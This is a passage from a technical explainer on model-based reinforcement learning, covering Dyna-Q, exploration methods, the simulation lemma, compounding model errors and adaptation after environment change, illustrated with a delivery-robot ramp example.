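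The number of states affects N only through the logarithm, whereas the number of visits needed to estimate a whole row accurately grows in proportion to the number of states. With a million states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the main factor in the formula is 1,000, although each row contains a million probabilities. The agent can thus find a good policy even with far too little data to estimate the individual probabilities. This is because planning only requires the average value of the next state, and the accuracy of an average over N samples does not depend on the number of states.

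The difficult part of the proof is that the agent chooses its policy using the same samples it used to build the model, so the policy's value in the model is a biased estimate of its real value. Agarwal and colleagues address this with an auxiliary decision process that separates the policy from the samples.

Their theorem covers errors up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 out of a maximum of 100 when γ = 0.99. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantee to the full range of errors by slightly modifying the method, for instance by adding small random amounts to the rewards before planning. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) proves a bound that covers the full range without modifying the method. This bound matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors,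 when the permitted probability of failure δ is very small.

All three results assume that the agent has N samples of every action in every state, but a robot that collects its own data may never get them.

### Dyna-Q

Dyna-Q avoids solving the whole model after every real step. Instead, the agent makes a fixed number of small updates based on simulated experience. It keeps a table Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In Sutton and Barto's version, each time step has five parts:

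1. The agent acts, usually taking the action with the highest Q in the current state s and occasionally a random one.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It learns directly from this transition by applying the update Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where α is a step size between 0 and 1.
4. It updates the model by recording r and s′ as the outcome of action a in state s.
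5. It replays simulated transitions. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there at random, looks up the outcome in the model, and applies the update from part 3. It repeats this n times.

With n = 0, this is Q-learning, a standard model-free method.

Sutton and Barto tested the algorithm in a maze with 47 states. The agent can move in four directions and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, after which a new episode starts. The first episode took about 1,700 steps regardless of how many planning steps the agent used. Five planning steps per real step cut the learning time from about 25 episodes without planning to about five, and 50 planning steps cut it only slightly further, to three.

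Planning helps because it passes information about the goal back through the maze more quickly. At the end of the first episode, only the last move before the goal has a positive value. Without planning, each later episode extends the learned route by one move. With 50 planning steps, the route reaches almost back to the start by the end of the second episode.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because the researchers tuned α and the rate of random actions for the agent without planning. But they note that this agent looks especially slow because it passes rewards back only one step at a time, and that other model-free methods do better. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports a similar result for a related Dyna agent, which generally found the best path by its fourth trip when it took 100 simulated steps per real step.

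Planning reduces the real experience an agent needs, but not the computation. An agent with 50 planning steps makes 51 updates per real step. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot that may fall on the ramp, since simulated falls do no damage.

The maze is deterministic, so the model needs to store only one outcome for each action. On the ramp, after a single fall, such a model would predict a fall on every crossing until the robot next crossed successfully. Even in a maze, if someone blocks a path, the model stays wrong until the agent retries that move.

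When outcomes are random, the model can store counts instead. The agent can then average over all outcomes, weighted by p̂, or draw one at a time. Averaging gives exactly 7.5 for the ramp, while the mean of 100 simulated crossings has a standard error of 1.1. Drawing is more useful when there are many possible next states. With 1,000 equally likely next states whose values are already correct, Sutton and Barto's formula implies that 100 draws remove about 90% of the initial error with a tenth of the computation of a full average.

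### Replanning at every step

Dyna-Q plans in the background, gradually improving a table that the agent consults when it needs to act. Model-predictive control, a common approach in robotics, instead makes a new plan for each decision. The agent uses its model to compare possible sequences of its next H actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes where it ends up, and plans again from there. If the robot slides sideways on the ramp, its next plan starts from its actual position.

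Planning at decision time also lets a new estimate take effect immediately, whereas Dyna-Q first has to spread the change through its table of action values. But the agent has to complete a search before every action. Sutton and Barto recommend planning at decision time when the agent does not have to respond quickly, as in chess, where a program may have minutes for each move. They recommend planning in the background when speed matters.

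The search also has to look far enough ahead. From the loading dock, a one-step search finds a reward of 6 for the lift and nothing for driving to the junction, so the agent chooses the lift. A two-step search finds the 6.75 available via the ramp. An agent can compensate for a short search by adding an estimated value for the last state the search reaches. Searching deeper usually improves decisions if the model is perfect, but with a learned model, each extra step depends on predictions that may already be wrong.

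Model-predictive control corrects errors about where the robot is, but not errors in p̂. With an estimate of 0.95, the robot chooses the ramp each time it replans from the junction, just as it would with value iteration.

### Optimism under uncertainty

A planner that relies on the best available estimate can make an early mistake permanent. For example, the delivery robot might abandon a good ramp after an early fall. Occasional random actions eventually provide new data about the ramp, but they do not target what the agent is uncertain about.

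Averaging over the uncertainty does not solve the problem either. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza et al., 2025) describes planners that maximize the average return over a Bayesian posterior. On the ramp, the average reward 50p − 40 is linear in p, so only the posterior mean affects the result. After three arrivals in three crossings, a robot with a uniform prior still prefers the corridor and takes it on every later delivery, even though it knows very little about the ramp.

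Optimistic methods instead plan with the most favourable model that is consistent with the data. The agent then either earns a high return or learns from acting that the model is wrong. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies this optimism to any action with fewer than K trials. It assumes a finite table of states and a known upper limit on rewards. Its cutoff is also abrupt, so with K = 100, an action with 99 trials counts as unknown, just like one with none.

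UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, reduces its optimism gradually. For each state and action, it considers every row within a certain L1 distance of p̂, and this distance shrinks as visits accumulate. It then finds the model and policy that together give the highest long-run average reward. Within each row, it moves as much probability as the distance allows to the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled its visits to some state and action, and then plans again.

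Suppose the true p is 0.8, so the corridor is better, and the robot uses the 95% bound for two outcomes from the previous section. It adds half the L1 bound to p̂ and takes the ramp as long as the total is above 0.9. If its success rate stays at 0.8, it tries the ramp about 185 times and falls 37 times before it switches to the corridor. UCRL2 would take even longer because it uses a wider bound that covers all states and actions at once. UCRL2 also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false if a fall can destroy the robot. Methods for avoiding unsafe actions therefore often plan for the worst plausible model instead.

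Searching over both models and policies is usually too expensive for large problems. SOMBRL plans with the mean prediction and adds the epistemic uncertainty to the reward, so the agent maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖].

Here σ is the epistemic uncertainty about the next state, for example the disagreement of an ensemble, and λ is its weight. With λ = 0, the agent plans using only its mean estimate, and with a very large λ, it explores almost all the time.

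Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ, this objective is at least as high as each policy's true return, with high probability. Maximizing it is therefore a form of optimism. They also bound the regret, the total return the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. For common kernels, the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

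The proof assumes bounded rewards, continuous dynamics that a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can represent, and calibrated uncertainty. The larger experiments use neural networks and tune λ automatically, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them. Ensembles can also be badly calibrated, as Singh's tests on a legged-robot model showed.

In the experiments, SOMBRL helped most when rewards were rare or actions were penalized. Dreamer with SOMBRL performed about as well as the original on most visual tasks and better on two. In one of these, the Atari game Venture, the original earned no reward. The original also failed on two control tasks with an added penalty for large actions, while the version with SOMBRL scored much higher.

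In another test, a small radio-controlled car learned to drift into a parking space in 20 real episodes with the uncertainty bonus. Without the bonus, the same underlying method succeeded in only one of five attempts. In the other four, the car learned to stay where it was. This is the ramp problem again, because a car that does not move gets no data about moving.

### Posterior sampling

To explore with posterior sampling, an agent draws one complete model at random from its posterior at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for that model, and follows the policy until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with the new data. Using one model for the whole episode lets the agent finish explorations that take many steps. A robot that drew a new model at every step might set off towards an unfamiliar part of the building and turn back halfway.

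On the ramp, the robot draws a value of p from its Beta posterior and takes the ramp if the value is above 0.9. With a uniform prior, its choices compare with certainty equivalence as follows:

| Crossings so far | Certainty equivalence | Chance of taking the ramp with posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 10% |
| 1 fall | Corridor | 1% |
| 3 arrivals | Ramp | 34% |
| 19 arrivals, 1 fall | Ramp | 64% |
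| 95 arrivals, 5 falls | Ramp | 95% |

After 95 arrivals in 100 crossings, the posterior is Beta(96, 6), and about 5% of the draws are below 0.9 and send the robot through the corridor. Each of these deliveries lowers the estimated reward by about 2.5 and provides no new information, since the corridor is already known to work. If the robot falls on its first crossing, it will still try the ramp again, but this takes an average of 100 deliveries.

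*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves that the average regret of posterior sampling grows no faster than τS√(AT), ignoring logarithms, where τ is the episode length, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improves the bound by a factor of √S and reports that posterior sampling far outperformed UCRL2 in simulations. It credits the original method to Strens (2000).

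These bounds apply to the average over problems drawn from the agent's prior. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, the agent may still learn slowly on some hard problems, and researchers have since combined posterior sampling with optimism to obtain worst-case guarantees. The agent must also draw a model from its posterior, which is easy with a table of counts (one Dirichlet draw per row) but often intractable with more complex models. A common approximation is to pick one member of an ensemble for each episode.

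### Bayes-adaptive planning

Neither optimism nor posterior sampling calculates how much a new observation is worth. Bayes-adaptive planning does so by treating the agent's posterior b as part of the state:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a, b) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′)]

Here p̄ is the posterior mean probability, and b′ is the posterior after the agent observes s′. The value of an action therefore includes any improvement in later decisions that its outcome makes possible. If the prior is appropriate, no other policy has a higher expected return, and the agent does not need a separate rule for exploration.

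Suppose the robot has arrived seven times in seven crossings. With a uniform prior, its posterior mean is 8/9, which gives the ramp an average reward of 4.4, so the corridor is better for a single delivery. But with four deliveries left and no discounting, starting with the ramp yields 20.4 in total, compared with 20 for starting with the corridor. The robot gives up 0.6 on the first delivery, but if it arrives, it has reason to keep using the ramp, and if it falls, it can use the corridor for the other three. With only three deliveries left, the information no longer makes up for the lower reward on the first delivery, and starting with the ramp yields 14.8 instead of 15.

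The calculation is exact but becomes intractable because the number of possible posteriors grows so fast. With ten state-action pairs and two outcomes each, there are about 5 × 10²¹ ways to distribute 100 observations among the counts, so practical versions examine only a sample of possible futures. The result also depends on the prior. A robot that starts out almost certain that ramps are dangerous may correctly calculate that it should never try one.

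It is unclear how much these methods matter outside small problems. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the theory of exploration as essentially complete for many problems with a single decision per round, such as choosing which news article to recommend, and companies use the resulting algorithms widely. For long sequences of decisions, Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration helps in practice and in which domains. Dreamer, for example, explores by keeping its policy partly random, using a training bonus that rewards randomness.

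## How errors in the estimate become losses

Certainty equivalence gives an agent the best policy for its estimated model, but the agent earns rewards in the real environment. For the delivery robot, an arrival is worth 50 more than a fall. If it estimates p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.90, it overvalues the ramp by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for a single delivery. In a longer task, an error at one step also changes which states the agent expects to reach later, so its effect on the value can be much larger.

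### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in an estimated model can be from its value in the real environment. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to analyse exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two decision processes with the same states, actions and discount factor. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows them. If the model's next-state probabilities under the policy are within an L1 distance of ε of the true ones in every state, then

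|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the true value and V̂ is the value in the model. If the expected rewards are also off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

The usual proof compares the two Bellman equations. The rewards cancel, which leaves

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

Here P and P̂ contain the true and estimated transition probabilities under the policy. The first term is the error from the current step. A row with an L1 error of ε misplaces at most ε/2 of the probability, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second term is the error from all later steps, which is at most γ times the largest value error D. Therefore

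D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single misplaced transition can cost, and the other reflects how many steps the agent has in which to misplace one.

Lobel and Parr show that this argument counts some errors more than once. It adds a new error of ε/2 at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced, so over a long task the total misplaced probability can exceed 1.

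Tracking the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions gives a tighter bound than adding up L1 errors. The overlap is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. For the ramp, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90 for an arrival and 0.05 and 0.10 for a fall, so the overlap is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. If the L1 error in the transition probabilities is at most ε, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the existing overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. With ε = 0.02, adding up L1 errors would allow the distributions to have no overlap after 100 steps, but this bound guarantees an overlap of about 37%.

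The overlapping probability earns the same reward in both processes. The rest can differ by at most 1 per step, so the value error is at most the discounted sum of 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ over all steps, which is

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The two bounds are close when errors are small and far apart when the agent plans a long way ahead with a moderately wrong model:

| γ | ε | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
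|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 (no information) | 83 |

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the original lemma allows an error of 99 out of a maximum of 100, while the tight bound allows about 50. No bound proportional to ε can improve on the original, because the original has the same slope as the tight bound at ε = 0.

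Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible under these assumptions. One state earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. In the real environment, the agent stays in the first state forever, which is worth 100 when γ = 0.99. In the model, it has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to the second state. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on value as a 1% chance per step that the task ends, so the error roughly doubles that chance and halves the value. A model can also overestimate value. If a robot's model leaves out a 1% chance per step of a fall that destroys it, its estimate of its future reward may be twice the true value.

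Even the tight bound describes the worst case, in which every error shifts probability from the best states to the worst, or the reverse. For an agent that has tried every action 10,000 times in every state, with two possible outcomes for each, the bound on the value error could still be more than half the maximum at γ = 0.99. Yet Agarwal and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence needs nearly the fewest samples possible. This is because random sampling errors partly cancel when the agent averages over next states, while the lemma allows for errors in any direction. But a network that extrapolates badly, or an estimate made before the environment changed, can be wrong in the same direction everywhere.

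### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A planning agent has a different problem, because it may choose the wrong policy. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the best policy in the model. Lobel and Parr split the loss from using π̂ into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is at least as good as any other policy in the model. The other two parts are value errors for a fixed policy, so the bound applies to each. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, this limit is about 99.5, only slightly below the largest possible loss.

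The agent loses reward only if the errors change the order of its options. Suppose the true p is 0.95, so that the ramp is worth 7.5 and the corridor 5. With an estimate of 0.99, the robot overvalues the ramp by 2 but loses nothing, because it takes the ramp anyway. With an estimate of 0.89, it undervalues the ramp by 3, takes the corridor, and loses 2.5 on every delivery. Wrong choices between nearly equal options are common but lose little reward. If the true p were 0.91, for example, the robot would lose only 0.5 per delivery by taking the corridor.

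Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, measured both kinds of error in a small simulation of engine replacement. The engine has low or high mileage, and in each period the operator keeps or replaces it. The best policy is to keep it at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. Rawat estimated the transition probabilities 200 times for each of eight sample sizes and solved the resulting models.

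| Samples per state and action | Mean L1 error | Mean value error | Mean bound | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.156 | 0.50 | 14.0 | 100% |
| 250 | 0.050 | 0.16 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 100% |

The value error fell by a factor of about 14 between the smallest and largest samples, but the decisions did not improve because they were already correct in every run. Rawat's bound is twice as large as the one in Lobel and Parr's version of the lemma, though even half of it is about 14 times the actual error. The problem was also easy, because three of the four state-action pairs have only one possible outcome, so the model had just one uncertain probability to learn.

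The factor of two also depends on the agent finding the best policy for its model, which it may fail to do. In another of Rawat's simulations, a producer learns a demand curve while deciding how much to sell. All the model-based learners estimated the curve to within 4%. In one setting, a learner that solved its estimated model exactly lost about 12 units of reward over 500 steps compared with the optimal policy. A learner that improved its policy using noisy gradient estimates from five-step simulations lost 657. When Rawat made these gradient estimates less noisy, the loss fell to 38, so most of the difference came from the planning method rather than the model.

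Conversely, a model can have a small average error and still lead to bad decisions. Rawat describes experiments by Lambert and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. In these experiments, the correlation between a model's likelihood score and the agent's reward was as low as 0.07. They could also alter a model so that its likelihood score stayed the same while the reward fell by half. An average over all predictions gives little weight to the few transitions that determine which action is best.

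Some researchers therefore train the model to predict only quantities that matter for planning. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns to predict rewards, values and the moves its search recommends, without reconstructing what it observes. According to Rawat, it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules. But a model trained this way only has to be accurate for the policies and values used in training, so it may become inaccurate when the policy changes.

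### Errors that compound over simulated steps

When an agent simulates several steps, each prediction becomes the input for the next. A small error in the robot's predicted position changes its predicted action, and both affect the next prediction. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for deterministic environments using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. If L_f is the constant for the dynamics and L_π the constant for the policy, a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most k = L_f(1 + L_π) per step. The 1 accounts for the difference in states, and L_π for the resulting difference in actions.

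If each prediction multiplies the existing error by at most k and adds a new error of up to 1 cm, the total error after t steps is at most 1 + k + k² + … + kᵗ⁻¹ cm. With k = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm. With k = 1, it can reach 50 cm after 50 steps, and with k = 1.1, it can reach about 16 cm after ten steps and more than 11 metres after 50. A model accurate enough for a robot that naturally returns to its path can therefore be useless for one balancing on a single wheel.

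Timor and colleagues turn this into a bound on the return. If the model's worst error is ε_dyn for the next state and ε_rew for the reward, the return in the model differs from the real return by at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / ((1 − γ)(1 − γk)),

where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The bound requires γk < 1. With γ = 0.99, differences between states can grow by at most about 1% per step, and Timor and colleagues leave less stable cases open.

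The bound held in all 525 configurations tested, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard control problem, and it was almost exact in the most extreme cases. For the median configuration, however, it was about 29 times too large on the control problem and 286 times too large on the synthetic one. Errors can therefore compound almost as badly as the theory allows, but in most of these tests they did far less damage.

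A learned model's errors can also take it to states unlike those in its training data, where its next prediction may be much worse than its average accuracy suggests. One proposed remedy is to train the model on its own imperfect predictions so that it learns to recover from them, but Rawat notes that this can also make the model unstable.

### Model exploitation

Because the planner searches for the action with the highest estimated value, it is more likely to choose an action whose value the model overestimates than one whose value it underestimates. This tendency is called model exploitation.

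An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate what it will get, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose a robot has ten routes, each worth 5, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is about 8.1 on average, but whichever route the robot takes is worth 5. With 100 routes, the highest estimate is about 10 on average.

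In this case the robot gets less reward than it predicted, but its choice loses nothing because all the routes are equally good. It loses reward when the overestimated routes are worse than the alternatives. Suppose it has an accurate estimate of one route, which is worth 5, and little data on nine others, which are each worth 2. If the errors for those nine have a standard deviation of 4, there is a 90% chance that the robot estimates at least one of them at more than 5. It then takes the most overestimated route and loses 3. A planner that compares sequences of actions has many more opportunities to make this mistake, since four possible actions at each of ten steps give over a million plans.

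Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measure exploitation by how far the real return can fall below the return in the model. Their upper bound on this gap depends on the number of simulated steps and the largest model error in the region where the agent uses the model. This suggests simulating fewer steps or avoiding regions where the model is inaccurate.

Acting on an overestimate can also correct it. If the robot takes an overestimated route, it gets data that lower the estimate, and optimistic planning methods rely on this. It works only if the robot survives the attempt and updates its model. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets the new data.

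### Hallucinated values

Dyna agents are vulnerable to another error because they update the value of a state using the estimated value of the next state. If a learned model predicts a next state that cannot occur, the agent uses a value that it has never checked against experience. Jafferjee (2020) proposed in *Chasing Hallucinated Value* that this is an important reason why Dyna agents fail with imperfect models. According to this hallucinated value hypothesis, updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states prevents the agent from learning a good policy.

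*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with BorderWorld, a grid with a border that the agent cannot enter. A neural network that has learned that "west" reduces the x coordinate by one may predict the same change next to the border, placing the agent inside it. If the value there happens to be high, planning raises the value of moving west. The agent then keeps pushing against the border instead of heading for the goal. It never reaches the imaginary state, so it can't correct that state's value from experience.

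The researchers compared different ways of simulating experience. A successor model predicts what follows a state, while a predecessor model predicts what could have come before it. The agent can update values using the reward from one step or the rewards from several. The researchers proposed a new combination, which starts from a real state, simulates backwards and adds up the rewards along the way. It may still produce impossible states, but every update uses the value of the real state where the simulation started. The errors therefore mainly affect the values of states that the agent will never visit.

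In BorderWorld, the researchers planted the false transitions in an otherwise perfect model and gave every state a high initial value. The three methods that updated real states towards simulated ones soon stopped improving. The new method and a simpler one, which simulates only one step backwards, earned far more reward. The results confirm that the mechanism can occur, but the researchers designed the experiment to produce it.

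The researchers then tested learned models on three standard tasks, with 30 runs per method. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable methods did worse than Q-learning without planning, so the simulated experience was harmful. The new method did best on both tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, all but one of the planning methods outperformed Q-learning. These results do not show how much of the new method's advantage comes from avoiding hallucinated values, because it also spreads reward information more quickly. This speed seems to matter in Puddleworld, where the single-step backward method did worse than Q-learning even though it avoids the problematic updates.

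Updating the model every 32 steps did not remove the pattern in Catcher and Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that new experience corrects only some of the errors. An agent may investigate a state with a falsely high value, but it avoids states with falsely low values and so gets no data about them. Predecessor models have the further weakness that their correct predictions change as the policy improves, because the policy affects which states the agent is likely to have come from. The researchers partly avoided this problem by collecting the initial data with a fixed policy.

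### Limiting the length of rollouts

The simplest way to limit compounding errors is to keep simulated rollouts short. Aminmansour and colleagues used a parameter between 0 and 1 to control how readily the agent extended a rollout. With models trained in advance, an intermediate setting of their new method gave the best result on all three tasks. Very short rollouts spread information about rewards slowly, while long ones relied on increasingly inaccurate predictions. When the models kept learning, some methods did well at only one setting, so a good length for one task may not suit another.

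Short rollouts can also make the agent neglect later rewards unless it adds an estimated value for the last simulated state. Rawat describes TD-MPC2, an agent that does this using compressed internal states. With one set of parameters for 104 simulated control tasks, it outperformed DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method. The comparison is between whole agents, so it does not isolate the effect of shorter rollouts. The planner can also exploit errors in the estimated value, as it does errors in the model.

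### Stopping rollouts when uncertainty is high

A fixed rollout limit is too short where the model is accurate and too long where it is not. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that uses an ensemble's uncertainty to decide when to stop. Infoprop also changes how the agent simulates each step, because the standard method of sampling from a random ensemble member each time mixes the members' disagreement with the environment's own randomness.

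Infoprop first combines the members' predictions into one estimate of the environment, with mean μ and random variance σ². Members that predict less noise get more weight. It then treats the disagreement u as noise that the model has added, and corrects each sample ŝ for it. In one dimension, the corrected next state has

mean = μ + K(ŝ − μ)
variance = (1 − K)σ²,

where K = σ²/(σ² + u). If the members agree perfectly, K is 1 and Infoprop keeps the sample unchanged. If they disagree strongly, K is close to 0 and the sample has little influence.

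In the earlier example, five networks predict how far the robot slides on the ramp. With a light parcel, σ² is 9 cm² and the disagreement is 0.4 cm², so K is 0.96. With a heavy parcel, the disagreement is about 52 cm² and K is 0.15. If the standard method draws a slide of 20 cm with the heavy parcel, Infoprop moves the mean back to about 15 cm, close to the combined estimate of 14 cm. Over many samples, the simulated slides have a standard deviation of 3 cm with Infoprop and nearly 8 cm with the standard method.

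The combined estimate can still be wrong after the disagreement is removed from the samples. For example, the heavy parcel might really slide 25 cm, as one of the networks predicts. Infoprop therefore tracks how uncertain the corrected state remains once the sample is known. This remaining variance, (1 − K)σ², is about 0.4 cm² for the light parcel and 7.7 cm² for the heavy one. Infoprop converts the variance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which represents the information lost by using the model instead of the real environment.

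The rollout stops if the loss at a single step exceeds one threshold or the total loss exceeds another. The single-step threshold catches a sudden move into unfamiliar territory, such as the first simulated crossing with a heavy parcel. The threshold on the total catches small errors that would be acceptable alone but add up. In familiar regions, the agent can keep simulating for much longer than a cautious fixed limit would allow.

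Frauenknecht and colleagues combined Infoprop with a Dyna-style agent and tested it on common control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report state-of-the-art performance among Dyna-style methods, with substantially longer rollouts and more accurate simulated data. Infoprop was also part of the system that learned to race the Mini Wheelbot, but the comparison with a conventional controller does not show how much Infoprop contributed. The same group uses Infoprop rollouts to train safety filters for robots.

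Infoprop assumes that, wherever the agent uses the model, the ensemble is right on average and does not underestimate the environment's randomness. If all the ensemble's members make the same mistake, as in Singh's tests on a legged-robot model, Infoprop neither corrects the prediction nor stops the rollout. Models with compressed internal states are a particular concern because Berger and colleagues found misleadingly low disagreement in them. Frauenknecht and colleagues leave extending Infoprop to such models for future research. An ensemble trained before the environment changed may also agree on predictions that used to be correct, and the rollout then continues as if nothing had changed.

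## What happens when the environment changes after learning

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the ramp works 95% of the time. Then the ramp ices over, and the true probability p of a successful crossing falls to 0.6. The average reward on the ramp drops from 7.5 to 50 × 0.6 − 40 = −10, while the corridor still earns 5. The robot should switch to the corridor immediately, but it keeps using the ramp as long as its estimate of p is above 0.9. At first, that estimate comes almost entirely from crossings before the ice.

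### How old counts delay the correction

If the robot has 95 arrivals in 100 earlier crossings, m more crossings on the ice add 0.6m arrivals on average. Its estimate is then

(95 + 0.6m) / (100 + m).

After m more crossings, the robot's estimated probability of arriving is on average (95 + 0.6m)/(100 + m). This is below 0.9 when 95 + 0.6m < 90 + 0.9m, or m > 16.7, so the robot needs 17 more crossings and falls on 40% of them, or about seven. With 950 arrivals in 1,000 earlier crossings, the condition is 950 + 0.6m < 900 + 0.9m, or m > 166.7, so the robot needs 167 more crossings and falls about 67 times. Individual runs vary, and with the shorter record, six falls in a row would bring the estimate below 0.9.

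In general, a robot with n earlier crossings at a success rate of p₀ needs about

m = n(p₀ − c) / (c − p₁)

further crossings, where p₁ is the new probability and c is the threshold for switching. The delay is proportional to n:

| Earlier crossings | Further crossings before the switch | Expected falls | Expected loss compared with the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| 100 | 17 | 7 | 255 |
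| 1,000 | 167 | 67 | 2,505 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 667 | 25,005 |

Apart from rounding, the total loss is 2.5 for each earlier crossing, however slippery the ramp becomes. If p fell only to 0.85, a robot with 100 earlier crossings would need about 100 more before it switched to the corridor, but it would lose 2.5 on each instead of 15. The ramp used to beat the corridor by the same 2.5 per crossing, so a robot that plans with its best estimate loses its entire earlier gain from the ramp before it switches. Rules for forgetting old data can shorten the delay.

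A Bayesian estimate helps very little. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean drops below 0.9 after 15 crossings on the ice instead of 17 if there were 100 crossings before it, and after 165 instead of 167 if there were 1,000. After 100 crossings before the ice, the new value of 0.6 is about 15 standard deviations below the posterior mean. Because the calculation assumes that p never changes, the first falls on the ice count as chance failures on a ramp that is still good.

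Optimism makes the delay longer. Suppose the robot adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimate, using the 95% bound for two outcomes, and crosses as long as the total is above 0.9. Starting from 100 earlier crossings, it makes 77 more on the ice, falling about 31 times, before it stops.

The robot's estimate of the chance of crossing the ramp safely is still badly wrong when it switches to the corridor. A certainty-equivalent robot that started with 100 crossings has now recorded 105 arrivals and 12 falls, so its estimate is 0.897 when the true value is 0.6. That estimate is low enough for the robot to choose correctly now, but it may be too high for the next choice. If building work reduces the reward for the corridor from 5 to 4, the robot calculates a value of 4.87 for the ramp and returns to the ice.

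### Favourable and unfavourable errors

Suppose the ice melts and p returns to 0.95. The robot's estimate of 0.897 is now too low by about 0.05, a much smaller error than the overestimate of 0.35 when the ice formed. The robot lowered its estimate after that overestimate led it to take the ramp and fall. Now that its estimate is too low, it stays in the corridor and never makes the four successful ramp crossings in a row that would bring the estimate above 0.9 again. An alarm based on prediction errors would not detect the change either, because the corridor still works exactly as predicted.

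The robot lost 15 per delivery to the favourable error for 17 deliveries, or 255 in total. It loses only 2.5 per delivery to the unfavourable error, but the loss continues indefinitely. After 102 deliveries it has also lost 255, and it still has no evidence that anything is wrong.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied this asymmetry in people and organizations and called it the hot stove effect. They argue that repeating successful actions biases learners against risky and new alternatives, even if they don't dislike risk. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also makes learners more likely to persist with poor alternatives. Similarly, a delivery robot with a long record is less likely to abandon a good ramp after a few falls, but it also takes longer to abandon one that has iced over.

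Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that sampling an option less often after poor results is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner never avoids the option completely. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Although the true mean is 0, the expected average of all the samples is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

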